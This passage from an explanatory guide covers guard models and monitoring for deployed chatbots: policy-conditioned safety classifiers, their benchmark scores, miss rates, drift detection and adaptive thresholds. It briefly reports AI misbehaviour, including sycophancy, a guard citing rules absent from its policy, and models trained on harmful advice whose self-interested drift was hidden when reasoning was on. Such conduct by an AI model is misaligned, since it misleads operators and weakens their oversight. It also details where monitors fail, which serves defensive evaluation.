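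The model first learns by imitating these examples. After this stage, it may write "unsafe" as its first word and then use its reasoning only to justify that word. A further stage of training therefore rewards the model for its final verdict and leaves the first word out of the update. Getting "safe" or "unsafe" right counts for 80% of the reward, and naming the right rule counts for the rest.

The developers tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples, 500 of each kind in the table. The figures are the percentages of correct verdicts.

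| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B with reasoning | SingGuard with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally harmful, and a new rule forbids it | 52.4 | 64.8 | 75.8 |
| Normally harmless, but a new rule forbids it | 38.0 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Normally harmful, but no active rule forbids it | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| Normally harmless, and no active rule forbids it | 94.4 | 93.2 | 91.6 |

SingGuard's recall is 66%, compared with 45% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and its false-positive rate is only two percentage points higher, at 18%. The training helped it enforce new prohibitions, but SingGuard was slightly worse than both general models at passing normally harmful content that no active rule forbade.

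The hospital's dosing rule bans something normally harmless, and SingGuard missed 43% of violations of such rules. If the hospital wanted to miss at most one violation in ten, it could not rely on SingGuard unless the model did much better on the hospital's own rule.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, put the comparison between policies into the training objective itself. Their guard judges images. Three models first describe each image in neutral terms, for instance whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting, and take a majority vote. Ordinary code then applies each policy to the description, so the label for one image changes only when the policy does. The training pairs a policy that blocks the image, $q^+$, with one that permits it, $q^-$, and adds a penalty:

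$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\; m - [s(q^+) - s(q^-)]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe" and $m$ is the gap the developers want between its scores under the blocking and permissive policies. If $m$ is 2 and those scores are 3.0 and 2.5, the penalty is 1.5. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both, so its penalty is always 2.

The larger version of the guard was right 86% of the time on the kinds of policy it had trained on, but only 70% of the time on new ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a general model without this training, scored 70% on the first group and 78% on the second. Song and colleagues' guard still beat Gemini on a stricter measure, which gives credit only when a model follows a policy change on the same image. Llama Guard 4 was right about half the time, as guessing would be, since about half the images should pass.

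### Do general models now do as well?

General models often do as well as guard models, or better, on rules unlike those in the guards' training data. OpenAI has tested this with its own models. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two guards that anyone can download, which the company made by training its open general models to reason from a supplied policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model judges each text against several policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if the verdict on every policy is right. The larger guard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, up from about 32% for the models they were built from. GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%. A guard's accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. OpenAI doesn't give the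 number of policies, but if each text came with ten and errors were independent, a guard that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46.3%.

On ToxicChat, a public set of questions to a chatbot, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the larger guard, with an F1 of 81.0% against 79.3%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat a guard that reasons from the policy. An operator with a stable rule and many labeled examples may therefore want to train a classifier for it, and use the guard that reasons from the policy for rules that are new or change often.

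Feng and colleagues compared guards on DynaBench and on their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, which contains 1,000 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Most of the examples are records of agents at work. The researchers built the set by changing either the policy or the agent's actions while keeping the other the same. For example, they might change an agent that sends a file with permission into one that sends it without permission.

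| Accuracy | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 8B (Feng and colleagues) | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each dedicated guard did better than the other on its own developers' test, so a developer's results on its own test are weak evidence of how a guard will handle someone else's rules. GPT-5.2 beat both guards on DynaBench and beat DynaGuard on AdaptiveSafety.

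GPT-5.2's mistakes on AdaptiveSafety were mostly false alarms. It caught 94% of violations but wrongly flagged about 42% of acceptable examples, while AdaGuard caught 82% and wrongly flagged about 3%. A 42% false-positive rate would make a guardrail unusable when violations are rare. A dedicated guard can therefore be a much better choice for an operator whose rules resemble the guard's training data.

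The other guard of the same name comes from the bank Capital One. *ADAGUARD: Enhancing Safety and Policy Compliance with Reasoning-Enabled LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks users' requests, not the chatbot's replies. The researchers set aside 20 categories of request before writing any policies, so that the test policies would be new to the model. The guard scored an F1 of 88.2%, compared with 88.8% for Google's Gemma 4 26B, a larger general model.

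Those scores are weaker evidence than they seem of how well models apply unusual rules. Llama Guard 3 scored 73.7% on the same test, compared with 13.1% on DynaBench. The two tests calculate F1 differently, which may account for part of the gap. More importantly, Kazemi Rad and colleagues built their policies from public safety datasets, so a model can probably score well just by recognising ordinary harms.

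Their model needs less memory than Gemma, but it was slower when it achieved these scores. It took 7.5 seconds per request, compared with Gemma's 3.9, because it wrote over five times as much text. A hospital can run either a dedicated guard or Gemma on its own computers to keep patients' messages in the building, so privacy isn't a reason to prefer one over the other. The strongest argument for small guards is their speed when they answer directly. Song and colleagues' image guard took 0.16 seconds, compared with 6.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

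The general models in these comparisons already have successors, so a hospital choosing a guard should include a current one in its own test.

### Turning the first word into a score

As with Llama Guard, an operator can get a score from the probability of the guard's first word, "safe" or "unsafe". Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, calculate it from the raw number, $z$, that the model gives each option before it writes the word:

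$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the model gives "safe" a score of 1.4 and "unsafe" a score of 1.0, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.40. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.3 would act on the text, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. In OpenGuardrails, an operator can send a different threshold and a different list of active harm categories with every request. One guard could therefore serve parents and nurses with different settings, although choosing from a list of categories is less flexible than writing a new rule.

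The names of the settings could mislead an operator. Wang and Li call a threshold of 0.3 "low", 0.5 "medium" and 0.7 "high", but they also explain that a more sensitive check acts on weaker signs of harm and so needs a lower threshold. A hospital that chose "high" expecting the strictest check could get the loosest one, so it should look at the numeric threshold.

These scores need calibrating like any other detector's. Because the policy is part of the prompt, every edit to it voids the guarantee on false positives. The guard can start applying a new rule within seconds, but to restore the guarantee, the hospital has to relabel its calibration replies, some of which the new rule may forbid, and then score them again.

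### When reasoning is worth the time

Reasoning through the rules usually improves a guard's verdicts, but it can take more than ten times as long. SingGuard's hybrid mode saves time by stopping after the first word if the model gives "safe" or "unsafe" a high enough probability. Otherwise, it reasons through the rules before deciding. The last column shows how many copies of the model the health chatbot would need for its million replies a day if each copy checked one reply at a time.

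| | Accuracy under changed policies | Seconds per check | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.0% | 0.43 | 5 |
| Hybrid | 73.8% | 0.67 | 8 |
| Always reasons | 74.2% | 7.28 | 84 |

The hybrid mode provides most of the benefit for a small part of the computation. But it depends on the model's confidence, which *SingGuard* warns may be unreliable on unfamiliar data.

The Capital One model learns to decide for each rule whether to reason. During training, the developers compared its verdicts with and without reasoning and rewarded it most when reasoning corrected a mistake. Near the end of training, when the model chose to reason, doing so corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time and made a correct one wrong about 17% of the time, a modest net gain of about six percentage points.

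More reasoning can make a guard worse. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.7% in 8 seconds at its lowest reasoning effort and 77.7% in 63 seconds at its highest. It may have run out of tokens before giving a verdict, as the related gpt-oss-20b did in She and colleagues' experiments.

Li and colleagues' guard model, LPG, does most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that produce no text. It ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning and was more accurate on average. The operator can still see which rules the guard flags as broken, but not the reasoning that led to each flag.

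On its own platforms, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a reasoning guard examines. In some cases the guard runs while the user is already reading the answer, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if the guard finds a problem. This would be risky if the answer gave a wrong dose, because a parent might act on it at once. OpenAI also warns that a guard's written reasoning can include rules that aren't in the supplied policy, so a hospital investigating a wrong block should check the explanation against the policy itself.

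### Vague, conflicting and long policies

Test policies are clearer than real ones. Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from their collection, and several people who labelled 25 of the test conversations agreed on every one. A hospital's policy is likely to contain lines such as "Take extra care with advice about children", which two pharmacists could reasonably interpret differently. *SingGuard* acknowledges that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent verdicts, but none of the scores above measures how often this happens.

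Some conflicts come from the way a guard combines rules. In Song and colleagues' test, as in DynaBench, one broken rule is enough to make the verdict "unsafe". Suppose the hospital keeps the rule "Do not work out a dose from body weight" and adds another that says "Nurses may receive weight-based doses". A guard that checks each rule separately will still block the reply to a nurse, because the second rule doesn't change the first. The hospital should write the exception into the prohibition itself.

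The evidence on long policies is mixed. Qwen3's accuracy on DynaBench fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. Feng and colleagues' 8B guard was still 88.4% accurate on policies with 51 to 100 rules, and it listed exactly the rules that were broken in 77.2% of cases. Both tests used different examples for long and short policies, so neither isolates the effect of length.

An operator can avoid the problem by checking one rule at a time, as Hoover and colleagues did for their labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for posts on the social network Bluesky. A small guard called Shieldstral receives the full policy ten times, once for each type of harm, and the post passes if all ten scores are below 0.5. But ten calls cost more than one, which is partly why the GOV.UK Chat team rejected a separate call for each rule. An acceptable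 post also has ten chances of being wrongly flagged.

Nearly all the tests of new rules rely on policies or conversations that language models helped to write. Kazemi Rad and colleagues say the natural next step is to test guards on policies from real deployments. The hospital can test its own policy now. For each rule, its pharmacists can write one reply that breaks the rule and a nearly identical one that doesn't, and check that the guard flags only the first. They can then delete the rule and see whether the guard passes both. Whoever has authority to edit the policy could rerun these checks after every change. A policy of 20 rules would need 40 short replies and no training.

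## How can an operator tell that a baseline is out of date?

A baseline can go out of date even if no one changes the policy or the threshold. Suppose the nurses' version of the health chatbot generates 100,000 replies a day, and its guardrail usually blocks 2.0% of them. Over the past few weeks, the block rate has risen to 2.4%, or 400 more blocked replies a day.

Drift in any of four places could explain the rise. The nurses may be asking different questions. The supplier may have updated the model that writes the replies, or the guard model that checks them. Or the hospital's reviewers may have become stricter. If they now reject borderline replies they used to accept, those replies drop out of the calibration set, and the threshold falls when the hospital next recalculates it.

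### One rise, four explanations

A change in the mix of questions can raise the block rate even if the guardrail works as before. Suppose dosing questions make up 10% of the traffic, and the guardrail blocks 11% of the replies to them and 1% of all other replies. The overall block rate is 0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.0%. If dosing questions grow to 14% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 2.4%.

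To find the cause, the hospital has to change one part of the system at a time and keep the rest the same. It can do this only if, while things were normal, it saved a set of questions, the replies to them, the guard's scores and the reviewers' labels.

| What changed | What the hospital would find |
|---|---|
| Users' questions | The mix of question types has changed, but the block rate within each type has not |
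| Generating model | An unchanged copy of the guard blocks more of the new replies to the saved questions |
| Guard model | The guard gives the saved replies different scores |
| Reviewers' standard | Reviewers give the saved replies different labels |

The hospital should rescore the saved replies first, because this needs no human labour and a changed guard would also distort the block rates in the first row.

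The guards in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* read the generating model's internal activity, so updating the model changes the guards' scores as well as the model's output. With thresholds unchanged, one guard flagged 2.2 times as many safe prompts after an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, while another flagged only about a quarter as many after Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. If false alarms fall because a guard is scoring everything lower, it will also miss more violations.

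### Updates to the generating model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. They used 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The share that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% in March to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%.

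GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. To help judge how much of that change was ordinary randomness, the researchers also ran each version twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's.

Some changes did not show in the average scores. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. Another result looked worse than it was. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%.

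OpenAI had given those versions different names, but suppliers can also change what a model does and keep the name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface in August and October 2025. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as sycophancy, as positive behaviour. In October it showed roughly ten times as much positive behaviour as negative. Different teams ran the two tests, which could account for some of the reversal, but GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both.

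*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to watch for unannounced changes. The operator sends the single letter "x" and asks for one word fragment, along with the model's log probabilities for the most likely candidates. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the operator collects two batches of responses and measures the average gap between them, then repeatedly shuffles the responses between the batches and measures the gap again. If the shuffled batches rarely differ by as much as the real ones, something has probably changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

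The researchers watched 189 model endpoints from 10 suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. No supplier confirmed any of them. Two replied that they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The method also picks up new hardware and software, and it doesn't show whether the replies got better or worse, so an alarm is mainly a reason to rerun the saved questions. It works only if the supplier returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, only 23% of the endpoints that responded did so.

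### Updates to the guard

A threshold can become invalid as easily when the guard improves as when it gets worse. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a public collection of prompts with a newer version of Perspective API, a free tool that rates text for toxicity. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and about 200 went the other way. The prompts whose scores fell most included some with non-American names and technical jargon, and those whose scores rose most included some with slurs. These changes seem like corrections, but anyone who kept the old threshold was now enforcing a much looser standard.

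Operators cannot adjust for an update in advance, because a newer guard may be stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version updates of language models that mark essays. All five changed how severe the marking was, but in no consistent direction, even within one supplier's models. An update can also make a guard give so many replies the same score that no new threshold can separate the acceptable ones from the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a judge of research proposals, with the same prompt and threshold. The new model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed.

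An operator can also have the judge continuously score saved replies alongside live ones. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls these saved replies anchors. If the judge's scores change on live traffic but stay the same on the anchors, the system under test has changed. If both change at about the same time, the rule attributes the change to the judge. In simulations with 200 anchors and no real change, the method raised no alarm in 58 of 60 runs. When the system had changed, the method identified this in 41 of 60 runs on one dataset and 56 of 60 on another, and most of the failures were missed changes. Because the rule attributes simultaneous changes to the judge, an operator applying it to a guard could overlook a change in the generating model if the supplier updated the guard in the same week.

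### When reviewers change their minds

The reviewers' labels are the standard for everything else, so drift in them is the hardest kind to notice. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out names from social media posts. Several added criteria when they saw an unexpected kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two practitioners began by failing any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how common this was, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

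Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and argue that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent labels can hide a changed opinion. The study was small and followed people through a single session with unfamiliar outputs, when opinions are likely to change fastest. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people in such studies are reacting to quirks of the outputs they see, in which case their criteria might change again with the next batch.

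The evidence on what happens over weeks is better. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would reappear. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable than the average, and one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confident evidence that their opinion had changed. Despite its title, the study is stronger evidence that reviewers are inconsistent than that their standards drift in one direction.

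A hospital can check whether its reviewers' standard has changed or they are just inconsistent by mixing old replies, unmarked, into their queue. Suppose reviewers relabel 200 old replies and change 20 labels. If ten went from acceptable to unacceptable and ten went the other way, the reviewers are inconsistent but no stricter. If 17 became unacceptable and only three became acceptable, the standard has probably changed, since a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. The hospital then has to decide whether the new standard is better. Reviewers who have seen a year of dosing errors may have good reasons to be stricter.

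### Comparing today with a fixed reference window

The hospital also needs a way to know when to start looking for a cause. The simplest tools compare recent data with a fixed reference window, such as the first month of service.

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, uses two common tests of this kind. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits scores. It compares the share of scores below each possible cut-off in the two periods and uses the largest gap as its measure of change. With 200 replies in each period, the gap has to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough, so the operator of a busy service will find statistically significant changes that make no practical difference.

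The Population Stability Index suits categories, such as types of question. If category $i$ had a share $r_i$ in the reference window and has a share $c_i$ now,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (c_i - r_i)\,\ln\frac{c_i}{r_i}$$

A common rule of thumb treats traffic as stable when the index is below 0.1. When dosing questions grew from 10% to 14% of the hospital's traffic, the index was only about 0.015, yet that change added 400 blocks a day. The rule doesn't account for the fact that the guardrail blocks some categories more often than others. The hospital would do better to multiply the new shares by the old block rates, as in the calculation above, to see how much of the rise in blocks the shift in traffic explains.

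### Control limits and running sums

Control charts, which factories have used for about a century, track one number from day to day. A chart with Shewhart limits raises an alarm when a day's value falls outside the mean plus or minus $k$ standard deviations, usually with $k = 3$. Suppose the hospital's daily block rate has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The limits are then 0.8% and 3.2%.

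A lasting rise to 2.4% is well below the 3.2% limit that triggers the alarm. At that level, ordinary variation pushes the rate above 3.2% on about 2.3% of days, so the alarm takes about 44 days on average (1/0.023) to go off. By then the guardrail has blocked about 17,600 extra replies.

The delay is so long because each day's check ignores the days before it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead. With block rate $x_t$ on day $t$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum is

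$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} - a\right)$$

The allowance $a$, usually 0.5, keeps the sum near zero when the rate is normal. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a limit, usually 5. A second sum does the same for falls. Here are four days after the rise:

| Day | Block rate | Standard deviations above the mean | After the allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
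| 1 | 2.3% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.9% | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 |

None of these daily rates would cross the three-sigma limits. But at an average of 2.4%, the sum grows by 0.5 a day and takes about 10 days to reach its limit. The next table gives the average time to an alarm for changes of different sizes, assuming the rates are independent and follow a bell curve.

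| New block rate | Three-sigma limits | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (no change) | 370 days | 465 days |
| 2.2% | 155 days | 38 days |
| 2.4% | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2.8% | 6 days | 4 days |
| 3.2% | 2 days | 2.6 days |

CUSUM detects small changes much faster than simple limits do, with slightly fewer false alarms. Simple limits are a little faster for very large changes, and an operator can run both.

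Real block rates vary more than chance alone would produce, because of weekends, flu outbreaks and new staff. If every reply had an independent 2% chance of being blocked, the daily rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.044 percentage points. A hospital that set its limits using that figure would get an alarm on about three days out of four. A flu outbreak also raises the rate for many days in a row, and CUSUM counts each day as new evidence. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks would help with the weekly pattern, but not with flu outbreaks.

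The mean is uncertain too. If the hospital estimates it from 30 days of data, the estimate is typically off by about 0.07 points. CUSUM adds that error to the sum every day, which shortens the average time between false alarms from 465 days to about 215. A longer reference window reduces the problem, provided nothing drifted during that time.

### Alarms for a system that reacts to its users

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts these methods into one general form. The operator turns each completed interaction into a score $Z_t$, which might be a safety rating or a record of whether a reviewer corrected the reply. The alarm time is

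$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\}$$

or the first moment at which a statistic $W_t$, calculated from the scores so far, exceeds a limit $b$. Statisticians call $\tau$ a stopping time, because the decision to stop at time $t$ uses only information available by then. For Shewhart limits, $W_t$ is today's distance from the mean in standard deviations and $b$ is 3. For CUSUM, $W_t$ is the running sum and $b$ is 5.

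In the simplest model, the scores follow one distribution before an unknown time $\kappa$ and another afterwards. The operator sets $b$ to limit false alarms before $\kappa$ and wants the shortest possible delay $\tau - \kappa$. Xie argues that this model is too simple for chatbots because one interaction affects the next. For example, a nurse who gets an unhelpful reply rewords the question. The operator should therefore look for a change in the distribution of each score given what came before it. This goal is sensible, but Xie's article is a discussion piece with no experiments, and it doesn't show how to estimate that distribution for a real service.

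After an alarm that the baseline may be out of date, the operator might recalibrate, bring in human reviewers or switch off one feature. Any conformal guarantee from before the change may no longer hold, and the operator may need to suspend it until there is a new calibration set.

### A few human labels and many model labels

A stable block rate doesn't show that the guardrail is working. If the model starts to make a new kind of dosing error that the guardrail can't detect, the rate may not change. The hospital would have to measure errors directly, which requires expert labels. NIST AI 800-4 lists the shortage of reliable labels among the gaps in monitoring.

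Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small number of human labels by adding many from a model. Suppose a language model judges 15,000 replies and marks 3.0% as wrong. Pharmacists check another 1,000 and find errors in 2.6%, while the model marks 3.2% of those same replies as wrong. The model has overstated the error rate by 0.6 points on the replies that both checked, so the corrected estimate is 3.0% − 0.6% = 2.4%. In general,

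$$\text{estimate} = \eta\, m_{\text{many}} + h_{\text{few}} - \eta\, m_{\text{few}}$$

where $m$ is the error rate according to the model, $h$ is the rate according to people, and $\eta$ sets how heavily the estimate relies on the model. In this example $\eta$ is 1. The estimate is right on average however bad the model's labels are, because any bias appears in both $m$ terms and cancels. A good model makes the estimate more precise. The method chooses $\eta$ from earlier data, and lowers it towards zero if the model's labels turn out to be uninformative.

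The monitor calculates a cautious lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds a cautious upper bound on the original error rate by more than the operator's chosen tolerance. A control chart such as CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, whereas this method limits the probability of ever raising one. This limit depends on the human labels being correct, so the method doesn't protect against drift in the reviewers' standard.

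In the language-model experiment, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from public benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with its true answer, standing in for a human label, and 15 with only a model's label. From step 200, the questions included some that a larger model had answered incorrectly. The true average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The new method raised its alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the true answers raised its alarm at about step 530.

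The saving was modest, at 30 steps out of a delay of 250. A better labelling model helped more. The questions changed at step 200, and the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and about step 509 with the weakest model tested. Both methods were still slow, even though the settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. In the experiment, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit after 200 good steps. If the same sudden rise came after 2,000 good steps, it would take about 800. The longer a service runs well, the more slowly the monitor detects a rise, so a hospital might want to restart it on fixed dates and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

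### Testing an update before it goes live

When the supplier announces a new version in advance, the hospital can look for drift before any nurse sees it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. The operator writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for the model. For a programming assistant, the contract might require that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, all structured output be in the right format, and there be no security violations. The operator then groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would do and scores each group separately. If any group misses its requirement, a "compatibility gate" stops the update until someone has reviewed it.

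The researchers tested this with 25 programming prompts and seven of Anthropic's Claude models, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from model to model, but responses to tasks that called for structured output varied. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. An overall score could have hidden these differences, which supports scoring each group separately. But several comparisons were between large and small models, so they give little evidence of how much an ordinary update changes.

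A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, though the model's name hadn't changed. The researchers take this as a sign that the supplier changed the model without announcing it. They also report that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of such a change.

Chishti and colleagues admit that they "relied on intuitive thresholds" for their pass rates and leave open how to set better ones and how many runs are enough. Arithmetic gives part of the answer. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that passes five runs out of five could still be failing 45% of the time. To show that it passes at least 95% of the time, the hospital needs 59 passes in a row. To show that violations occur less than 1% of the time, it needs 299 clean results, and no number of tests can show that violations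 never occur.

Those counts assume independent tests, and five runs of one prompt provide less information than five different prompts. Żatuchin suggests running a small pilot and then repeating each prompt $4 \times v_r / v_p$ times, where $v_r$ is the variance between repeats of one prompt and $v_p$ is the variance between prompts. An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew that recommendation because it was based on synthetic data.

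*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, suggests recording the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. This catches changes that cancel out in the average. If an update unblocks 1% of replies and blocks a different 1%, the block rate stays at 2.0%, but the outcome changes for 2% of requests. It still misses a wrong dose in a reply that passes both times, so the pharmacists also have to read the answers to the dosing questions.

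Before comparing two versions, the hospital should compare the old version with itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) makes this "null test" a standard step and measures the smallest change the test can detect. To create drift of known strength, Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The drift showed up as self-interested behaviour and willingness to help with harmful requests, and a single score across all the questions would have missed it.

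One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If a hospital tests an update with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to make the chatbot faster, its test results may therefore not apply to the model it is running.

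## How are thresholds and detectors updated in use?

Suppose the hospital has found out why its block rate rose and wants to update the guardrail. The smallest change is to move the threshold, and the largest is to retrain the detector.

| Update | What changes | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | One number | A record of false alarms and correct passes |
| Recalibrate | The scores behind the threshold | A fresh set of labelled acceptable outputs |
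| Add to the guard's prompt or memory | The text that the guard reads | Reported mistakes, and a test set to catch side effects |
| Retrain | The detector itself | Many labelled examples of both kinds, then a new calibration set |

All four depend on someone finding out which verdicts were wrong, which is usually the hard part.

### Moving the threshold after every mistake

Conformal calibration sets a threshold once and assumes new outputs will resemble the calibration set. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, by Gibbs and Candès (2021), drops that assumption. They designed the method for predicting numbers such as share-price movements, but it also applies to a guardrail that flags outputs with low p-values.

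The guardrail starts at a working level $\alpha_1$, for instance flagging any reply with a p-value of 1% or less. After each acceptable output, the software adjusts the level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false-positive rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a false alarm and 0 after a correct pass.

Suppose the target is 1% and $\gamma$ is 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used. One false alarm lowers the level from 1% to 0.505%, so the next reply has to look more suspicious before the guardrail flags it. Each correct pass raises the level by 0.005 percentage points, so 99 of them restore it to 1%. If false alarms exceed one in a hundred, the level falls until they become rarer.

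The long-run rate of false alarms is guaranteed to approach 1%, however the data change. Once the level falls below zero, the guardrail flags nothing, so no false alarms can occur and the level must rise again. A similar limit applies at the top. Because the level is bounded, its rises and falls must nearly cancel, which happens only if about 1% of acceptable outputs cause false alarms. With these settings, the rate after $T$ acceptable outputs is within $199/T$ of the target. That margin is still about 20 percentage points after 1,000 outputs and reaches one point after 19,900, which would take about 100 days if the hospital confirmed 200 acceptable replies a day.

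The guarantee covers only this average. A guardrail could meet it while blocking every acceptable reply on one day in a hundred and none on the other 99, or while wrongly blocking 8.2% of clinicians' replies and 0.2% of the public's, in the proportions of the earlier example. The guarantee also doesn't cover recall.

The step size also has to suit the target. Gibbs and Candès tested a step of 0.005 with a 10% target, where one error lowers the level only from 10% to 9.55%. With the same step and a 1% target, two false alarms in a row lower the level from 1% to 0.01%. If the hospital has 999 calibration replies, no p-value can be lower than 0.1%, so the guardrail would then flag nothing until another 18 acceptable replies had passed. Until then, only a hard rule could stop a dangerous reply. A step of 0.0005 would prevent such swings, but the guarantee would take about ten times as long to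 become useful.

In the original experiments, the method predicted how much share prices would fluctuate. Over two-year stretches, it strayed from its target no more than chance would explain, while a version with a fixed level missed by a wide margin, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. Gibbs and Candès show four stocks, which they chose from 12 because the fixed version clearly failed on them, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. Both versions recalculated their limits every day from the latest 1,250 trading days, so a moving reference window alone did not prevent the fixed version's misses.

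### A steady error rate can hide a problem

Few tests of this method on language-model systems exist so far, and some concern other kinds of limits. *Green SARC* (2026) applies it to the cost of running AI agents. A cost bound set on short conversations was meant to cover the actual cost 90% of the time, but on long conversations it did so 98.8% of the time, so the system turned away work needlessly. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.02 brought the figure back to 90.0%.

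*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) illustrates how an adjusting threshold can keep errors near their target while making the output less useful. In its test, a system chose a set of plausible answers from ten options and aimed to leave out the right one only 10% of the time. When the questions shifted towards philosophy, a fixed threshold left out the right answer 48.6% of the time. A threshold that kept adjusting left it out only 10.7% of the time, but it did so by keeping 8.89 of the ten options on average. Sets that large are of little use, and an operator who monitored only the error rate would have missed the problem.

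The same could happen to the hospital. If a new model's acceptable replies all score higher, the guardrail can hold false positives at 1% by raising its threshold so far that it catches very little. The hospital should plot the threshold as well as the error rate. It can also keep applying the old threshold in the background without blocking anything. A sudden rise in how much the old threshold would have blocked is a useful warning.

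### When labels are late or missing

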